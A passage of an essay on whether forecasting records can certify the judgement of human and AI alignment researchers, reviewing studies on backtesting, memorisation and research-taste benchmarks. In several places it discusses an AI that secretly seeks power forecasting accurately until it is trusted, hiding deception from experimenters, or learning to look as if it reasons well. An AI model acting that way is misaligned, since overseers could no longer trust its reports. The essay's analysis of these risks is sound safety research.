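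The organisers suggested that such contests could help junior researchers demonstrate their ability. They also thought that someone who accurately predicts a senior researcher's view and still disagrees with it deserves a careful hearing, because that person evidently understands it. An alignment scheme could ask each candidate for two numbers, a prediction of the senior researcher's conclusion and the candidate's own conclusion. If the prediction was accurate, it would show that a dissenting candidate wasn't simply ignorant, though not which of the two was right.

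### Choosing questions that would change minds

Another approach still checks forecasts against real outcomes but looks for better questions. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three very good generalist forecasters. They asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then for events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability a lot. They turned the answers into 75 resolvable questions.

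Eight skilled forecasters, nearly all of them superforecasters, then gave a probability for each event and said how much their estimate of extinction risk would change if it happened or didn't. McCaslin and colleagues combined these into a "value of information", the size of the change a forecaster can expect from learning the answer. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1%, and an event with a 10% chance of happening would raise that to 5.5% if it happened and lower it to 0.5% if it didn't. The average change is 0.9 percentage points. An event that would raise the risk to 50% but has only a 0.1% chance of happening would produce an average change of about 0.1 points, so a question about it is less useful.

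McCaslin and colleagues compared their questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. That result would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time if the two sets were equally informative. Popular questions appear to be a poor guide to the long term, though the ninefold figure is only approximate because it comes from eight people.

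The highest-rated question, which asked whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths and governments would respond ineffectively, reached 6.3% of the maximum possible value. A question about developers having to shut down or destroy a costly AI that was seeking power reached 1.6%, and the best of the popular questions reached 0.3%. So even the best question that two dozen informed people could think of would leave most of the uncertainty in place. By about the time such questions had resolved and produced a prediction record, the record would no longer be useful.

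The ratings are also the forecasters' own guesses about how they would change their minds. The experts, who were mostly worried about AI, valued questions about whether alignment had succeeded, while the more sceptical superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm. If the sceptics are wrong about which early events lead to catastrophe, the answers to the questions they rate highly will not be very informative. The first of these questions resolve in 2030, when researchers can check whether the forecasters change their minds as they said they would.

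### Experiments that rivals choose together

Rivals can also choose the question themselves. Tetlock and colleagues, following the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, call this adversarial collaboration. Each side first learns to state the other's argument to the other's satisfaction. The two sides then design a study together, limit the excuses either may make afterwards, and each write down how likely their own view makes each result. Outside reviewers then penalize anyone who backs out of a bet without a testable reason.

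In Tetlock and colleagues' example, sceptics give a 10% chance that expertise will have a clear effect on forecasts more than 25 years ahead, and optimists give 50%. If the effect appears, the odds shift fivefold towards the optimists, so a reader who gave each side even odds would now give the optimists 83%. If it doesn't, the odds shift 1.8-fold towards the sceptics. Writing the numbers down matters because Tetlock found in earlier work that experts tend to remember giving higher probabilities to what happened than they did.

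One proposal for AI risk would have Yudkowsky and LeCun find an experiment whose result they predict differently. A team with mixed views would run it, and whoever was wrong would concede in public. Of all the repairs, this one depends least on anyone's judgement being sound, because the experiment would reveal the right answer even if every expert expected the wrong one.

However, the odds only compare the two rivals. LeCun could beat Yudkowsky on a question even if both were wrong about why the model behaved as it did. The rivals also have to find an experiment whose outcome they disagree about, which Christiano and Yudkowsky found hard even when they were free to choose any event. And the loser can always say that the model was too weak for the theory to apply.

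Forecasters can limit the last excuse in advance. A pessimist who expects deception only above some level of ability could name a test of that ability and give a probability that the first model to pass it will deceive its developers in a specified setting. If the optimist gave a probability for the same model, their forecasts would differ on a system that somebody is likely to build within a year or two. This won't help with a pessimist who thinks the first model able to deceive will also be able to hide the deception from the experimenters, since on that view both sides should expect the experiment to find no deception.

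## Prediction records as a credential for AI systems

A human researcher needs years to build a long prediction record, but an AI system could build one in an afternoon, at least on questions whose answers someone already knows. Companies that plan to hand alignment research to AI will soon have to decide whether to trust systems that produce work faster than any panel can read it.

### Withholding the recent past

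The AI safety researcher Josh Clymer suggests a test in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*. The test responds to a worry Clymer calls "garbage-in, garbage-out". People train AI partly by rewarding answers they judge to be good. If they are confused about alignment, they will reward confused answers, and the AI will learn to repeat their opinions.

Clymer proposes that graders score how an AI reaches its conclusions, for example whether it changes its mind sensibly when evidence comes in. The graders would use questions they have no strong feelings about, such as how student loan policy affects university enrolment, and avoid ones like gun control. Developers would train several such agents under slightly different conditions and consult them together as a "parliament" of advisers.

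To test this, Clymer suggests keeping everything written after 2020 out of the training data. Developers would then ask the AI to forecast later events and see whether it discovers the main results researchers have found since. For alignment, they would withhold the field's research from 2020 to 2025. The AI couldn't have read, for example, that training on insecure code can make a model praise dictators, so developers could see whether it found anything similar on its own.

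The graders' confusion can't affect the forecasting part of this test, because forecasts are scored against what happens. But developers need an AI's opinion on whether to release the next model, not a rediscovery of results from 2023, and nobody knows the right answer to the release question.

Clymer gives a reason to expect the skill to carry over in the cases that matter. An AI whose abilities didn't extend to long, complicated work couldn't yet cause a catastrophe, and nobody would need to trust it with much. If its abilities do extend that far, the remaining question is whether it honestly reports what it has worked out. Clymer accepts that the test can't guarantee honest reporting, and that the whole plan fails if the AI is badly misaligned from the start.

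Critics in the discussion below the essay doubted that success on gradable tasks would carry over to other tasks. One argued that AI progress over the past decade has relied heavily on tasks with frequent intermediate feedback, and expected training on long tasks without such feedback to remain inefficient. On this view, an AI could become excellent at gradable tasks and stay mediocre at the rest. It might also behave differently when it could tell that people knew how to grade its work. Withholding enough knowledge from the AI to prevent this could severely limit its ability to do research.

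The critics also suspected that an AI rewarded for appearing to reason well would learn to appear so without reasoning well. One said that subtly bad AI research is dangerous because finding the mistakes can take longer than doing the work from scratch. Clymer replied that training would also reward the AI for finding such mistakes in its own work, though this only helps with mistakes the human graders can recognise.

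A study of ordinary office work gives the critics some support. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two lead Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

### Judgement without feedback

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wants AI systems to have good judgement where feedback is poor or absent, and he sets the bar at roughly the level of the best human safety researchers. He thinks judgement like that of Rohin Shah, Jared Kaplan, Daniel Kokotajlo or Nate Soares would probably be enough, even though these four disagree enormously. Poorer judgement within that range might make the work several times slower without ruining it. If so, a credential would mainly have to exclude candidates with bad judgement, which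 is the use that needs the least evidence. It wouldn't have to find the candidate who is right about alignment.

Greenblatt would use forecasting as a test only on an AI that nobody had trained to forecast. Developers would give the AI the task and a huge amount of computing power, then watch how it approached the problem. A good candidate might train a copy of itself to forecast, notice that its practice questions differed from the real ones, and combine several methods. A high score would then show that it could organise research on an unfamiliar problem. If a company had already trained the model on thousands of resolved questions, the same score might show only that the training had worked.

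Companies can sell accurate forecasts, so they have a reason to train AIs on forecasting, which would spoil it as a test. Greenblatt suggests training on some kinds of test and holding back others, to see how much of the skill carries over. Developers could also measure the carry-over directly by training AIs on short tasks with deliberately weak supervision, testing them on longer, harder tasks that people can still check with effort, and plotting how quickly the results get worse. Greenblatt doubts that the measurements will be clean enough to extrapolate with confidence.

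Greenblatt also suggests asking an AI to reproduce unpublished research. MIRI and CLR have unpublished work that may resemble the hardest alignment questions. The AI can't have read it, but someone would still have to judge whether the original work was right.

AI also offers a way to score an outlook after the fact. People who hold a given view of AI have rarely written down many dated forecasts, so the argument over Yudkowsky's record relied on a handful of old predictions. Greenblatt notes that developers might give an AI a particular way of reasoning and the information available at some past date, see what it predicts, and repeat this hundreds of times. People who hold the outlook might still say that the AI had imitated them badly.

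In other ways, a good prediction record is weaker evidence about an AI than about a person. Employers have long experience of how abilities go together in people, so they can learn a lot about a new colleague from a short work trial. They have much less experience of how abilities and motives go together in AI systems, and developers may build systems that differ in these respects far more than humans do.

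A test of this kind also assumes that the AI isn't deceiving its developers. An AI that secretly meant to gain power would have good reason to forecast accurately until it was trusted. In terms of Goldman's ratio, a good record is about as likely from such an AI as from an honest one, so it provides little or no evidence about which kind developers have. Greenblatt treats this as a separate problem that developers must solve first.

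### Many answers from one mind

It takes 1,344 independent questions to distinguish a forecaster who says 65% from one who correctly says 70%. A busy researcher would need 27 years to answer that many, but a model can do it in a day. Rival models can all answer the same questions, so organisers don't need to correct for differences in difficulty. Organisers can also remove one fact from a question to see whether a model's forecast changes.

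Running many copies of a model adds much less. Suppose each copy's forecast has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ. The average forecast of n copies then has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the correlation ρ between copies' errors is 0.5, averaging ten copies reduces the variance of the error to 55% of a single copy's, and averaging a million reduces it to 50%, the same as averaging two independent forecasters. Clymer's parliament is therefore only useful if slightly different training produces different mistakes. Nobody appears to have measured ρ for judgements about alignment.

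These shared errors also matter after an AI has its credential. A human adviser with a blind spot misleads one laboratory, where colleagues may notice, but laboratories that consult the same model will all have the same blind spot, and each may take the others' agreement as confirmation. A model's record also applies only to the version that made the predictions. Since a little narrow training can cause emergent misalignment, a company that adjusts a certified model can't assume the old record still holds.

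### Whether the AI has seen the answers

Organisers who want thousands of scored answers immediately have to ask about past events, a method called backtesting. Answers recalled from memory are not forecasts, but they are much harder to detect in a model than in a person.

Testers usually try to keep a model from recalling outcomes by asking only about events after its stated cutoff, the date when its training data ends, or by telling it to answer as if it were an earlier date. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) explains why neither method is reliable. A stated cutoff describes the training data rather than what the model has retained, and models recall outcomes even when told not to.

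Zhang and Stadie (2026) add in *TEMPO* that telling a model to ignore a fact fails when the fact is causally related to the forecast. Erasing facts from the model doesn't solve this, because the result of a March election can be used for a forecast dated April but not for one dated February. Zhang and Stadie instead train models to reason only from what was known on a given date. Their method first rewards a model for making no claims that depend on later events, and only then for accuracy. It may still miss a fact that influences the final number without appearing in the reasoning.

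Search engines also leak information about later events, even when results are limited to older pages, because their current rankings reflect which pages turned out to matter. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before the COVID-19 pandemic. It returns prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only afterwards.

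The cleanest solution is to train a model from scratch on old text, as Clymer's test requires. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, built a family of models this way, each trained only on data from before a fixed date. They treat the results as a lower bound on how accurately AI can forecast. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text published before 1930. Modern text can still get into the training data. According to *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 writes the phrase "Digitized by Google". That phrase is harmless, but a modern footnote or a wrongly dated file could contain an answer in the same way.

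These models are also far smaller than the ones whose judgement companies want to certify. For Clymer's test, a company would have to train a full-sized model on no text written since 2020, and that model would have little commercial value. Its training data would contain almost nothing about modern language models, the subject on which developers want its advice. Greenblatt suggests training the test model on another model's output if filtering the data proves too difficult, but if that other model was trained on later text, it might pass on information about later events.

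*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes a trial in astronomy that comes close to Clymer's rediscovery check. The protocol fully controls which documents the AI can look up, but the paper describes information already in the model as an unsolved threat to the results. The AI's questions are scored by what scientists went on to do, so an AI would get no credit for a good question that scientists neglected.

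### A dispute about what models remember

A 2026 experiment applied the rediscovery idea to alignment to try to measure research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. The experimenters took four recent alignment papers and hid everything except the main finding. They asked seven AI models to propose up to 64 follow-up experiments that a complete version of the paper would include. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, checked whether each proposal matched one of the hidden experiments.

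| Paper | Hidden experiments | Found by at least one model | Average for the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Spec Midtraining | 8 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Prefill Awareness | 12 | 10 | 8.8 |
| Alignment Pretraining | 9 | 7 | 5.0 |
| Conditional Misalignment | 7 | 2 | 2.0 |

The results depended more on the paper than on the model. The five experiments that no model found in the last paper all concerned inoculation prompting, in which developers openly ask for bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it elsewhere. After the experimenters revealed one finding about it, three strong models sometimes proposed the next step, but they missed the two deepest experiments in every run. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did at least as well as the more capable Fable 5 on all four papers, although most of the differences were within the noise.

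The experimenters had tried to rule out memorisation by showing each model the shortened paper and asking whether it recognised it. Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 said they remembered Alignment Pretraining, so the experimenters left both out of that paper's results. A critic pointed out that this was impossible for Haiku, which Anthropic had released in October 2025, two months before the paper appeared. Sonnet's training data also ended well before the paper appeared, so both models' claims to remember it were apparently false.

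The experimenters accepted the correction and tried another check, giving each model a paper's title and asking who wrote it. No model could name an author of Alignment Pretraining. Three models named four of Conditional Misalignment's five authors, but that wasn't good evidence of memorisation either, because those four had also written the well-known paper on emergent misalignment. Several models got an author's surname right with Li or Wang, which are common enough to match by chance.

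The critic had used a method that seems better. It gives a model a paper's title and authors and asks for as many details of the paper as it can recall. Testers can then compare its answers with the guesses of a model that definitely predates the paper. Both sides agreed that memorisation probably hadn't affected these results. But anyone who certifies an AI by its rediscoveries has to determine each time whether memorisation played a part, and a model's own account of its memory is poor evidence.

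The experiment also treats each published paper as the answer key, although there are many good ways to follow up a finding. For Conditional Misalignment, one model suggested giving testers only the trained model and seeing whether they could find what triggered its bad behaviour. The idea is sensible, but it earned no credit because the original team hadn't done it. No human researchers attempted the task, so the scores can't show whether a person would have found the missing five.

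### Forecasts of world events

AI systems can't have memorized the answers to questions about the future, and they now have respectable records on them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 94% of the time. The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

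The professionals still did better as individuals. Four of the ten beat every bot, and the professionals as a group took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots finished about 12 points behind the professionals, so adding many weak forecasters to a few good ones made the team worse.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July 2026. According to Dominus, the institute calculated that the lead of one top AI forecaster, Cassi, over the superforecasters would arise by chance about 41% of the time if they were equally accurate. The two comparisons suggest that the best AI systems forecast ordinary events about as well as very good human forecasters. If that were enough to certify judgement about alignment, several bots would already qualify, but most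 alignment researchers would not, because nobody has scored their forecasts.

### Forecasts of experiments

Alignment advice depends more on predicting experiments than elections. In October, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues tested AI models' ability to predict experiments in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026). They started with mediocre programs for eight old machine-learning competitions, such as identifying dog breeds from photographs. Three AI models proposed changes to the programs and implemented them. Five models then saw each proposed change, including the code, and predicted the new score. After dropping failed runs, the researchers had 269 changes to analyse.

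The best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, explained 49% of the variation in the results and got the direction of the change right 82% of the time. Fable 5.1 explained 41%, GPT-6 Astra 38%, and two Chinese models 18% and 13%. Bansal and colleagues estimate that a researcher who always ran the idea Opus ranked highest would get about 70% of the improvement that the best available idea offers over an average one. This makes Opus useful for deciding what to run first. The 82% may somewhat overstate its accuracy, because the experimenters had asked that half the changes make the score worse, and some of those were probably easy to spot.

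Bansal and colleagues also conclude that all five models underestimate large changes, but any imperfect forecaster would appear to do this, because unusually large results are partly surprises. When a change improved a score by two standard deviations, Opus had predicted about 1.2 standard deviations on average. A forecaster who explains 49% of the variation and states the right average for each case would have predicted slightly less than one. Starting from the predictions instead, the actual changes were about 80% as large as Opus predicted, and 60% to 75% as large as the other four models predicted. By this measure, all five models overstated the changes, and a user could correct for that by shrinking the predictions.

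Success on one kind of experiment was a poor guide to success on others. Opus explained 94% of the variation for classifying abusive comments and 39% for dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra ranged from 81% on one task to 2% on identifying leaves. The competitions were old and public, so the models may have read what worked in some of them. Opus did much worse in the study of side effects that Hunter and colleagues published the same month, where its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.21 to 0.35 with the real results. By comparison, explaining 49% of the variation corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.7. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, but a record of predicting competition scores would have greatly overstated how well Opus could predict what training does to a model's character.

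*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about the results of physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. AI models got between 14% and 26% right and human experts about 20%, so the best models were slightly ahead on accuracy alone.

The experts were better than the models at judging which results they could predict. Sehwag and colleagues asked both to rate how predictable each result was without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of their ratings.

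Suppose an expert calls a fifth of the questions predictable, and gets 80% of those and 5% of the rest right. Her overall accuracy is 20%, the same as a model that gets 20% of every kind of question right. If both correctly state their chance of being right on each question, the model's Brier score is 0.16 and the expert's is 0.07. Somebody deciding whether to spend a year on an experiment could use the expert's advice when she was confident and ignore it when she wasn't, but couldn't tell when the model was more likely to be right.

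The strongest models in the SciPredict test, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, are about a year old, and newer ones may be better calibrated. Organisers could easily check this by asking for probabilities instead of single answers. Bansal's study asked only for a predicted score, so it can't show whether Opus could tell that it would do badly on dog breeds.

### Choosing between safety proposals

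The test closest to alignment judgement is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which Anthropic published in August 2026. Experienced safety researchers scored research proposals that an AI model had written, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. *TASTE* kept only the pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five and where a researcher felt strongly confident. That left 92 pairs, each with a preferred proposal.

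Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, its margin of error is about ten points, so it probably did worse than the researchers, and it is doubtful that it did better than chance. Almost all the other models scored close to chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

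AI systems that forecast world events as well as professionals seem unable to tell which safety proposals experienced researchers will prefer. The simplest explanation is that forecasting and alignment judgement are different skills, so a good record in one is weak evidence of skill in the other. Forecasters can often start from the frequency of similar past events, but nobody has data on how often a given kind of safety proposal proved worthwhile.

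However, TASTE measures agreement with researchers, not whether the proposals would have worked. If the researchers' preferences are right 60% of the time, a perfect judge would agree with them on 60% of pairs and get the same score as Fable 5. The researchers' 77% agreement with one another doesn't rule this out, because they may make the same mistakes. Intersubjective scoring has the same weakness.

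The researchers' judgement is also open to doubt. Before they discussed the proposals, their estimated agreement was only 53%. In a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues, researchers choosing between research ideas did no better than chance, but they were predicting benchmark scores. TASTE's raters were also judging how much a project mattered, which no experiment settles directly. The 60% figure for a perfect judge is only a possibility, and a model's near-chance score is not evidence that its judgement is better than the researchers'.

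The comparison also favours the humans in one respect, because the researchers who set the preferences had talked to a colleague first, while each model judged alone and without a web search. One of the benchmark's makers accepted that a fairer conclusion would compare models with pairs of researchers after a discussion. The same person noted that each researcher had spent less than an hour on each judgement, and some readers thought that neither side had enough time to form a considered opinion.

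Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose two proposals addressed different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. If so, different instructions might close part of the gap.

An organiser could test whether forecasting results and choosing projects are different skills by carrying out some of the proposals. Before the work began, researchers and models would state the probability that each project would produce a particular result, such as a method that reduces deception on a test nobody had seen, and say which project in each pair they preferred. Running 92 pairs of projects would cost far more than TASTE did, but it would show whether the best forecasters are also the best at choosing projects.

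### Fixing known faults

AI systems do much better when a benchmark can judge their work. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes the agents that Anthropic presented in August. Teams of five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to reduce one of ten faults in small models, such as deception, sycophancy or power-seeking. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and a team could keep trying methods for up to 48 hours.

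For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Agents given a human idea to start from did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

The experimenters don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could learn from each attempt. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 methods, against about four human ideas per fault. If the agents' and humans' ideas were equally good and normally distributed in quality, the best of 150 would on average be about 1.6 standard deviations better than the best of four. Part of that advantage is real, because trying more methods usually turns up a better one. The rest is luck in measurement,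 although the agents' methods also beat the untrained models on benchmarks the agents had never seen.

In this kind of work, developers can measure the result of an agent's method, so they don't need a prediction record to decide whether to use it. Clymer's critics would say the agents do well because their results can be measured. The experimenters also found that agents optimising for a single benchmark produced methods that didn't generalise. Each fault therefore needed several good benchmarks, which humans chose. The agents' success doesn't show whether an AI could have chosen them.
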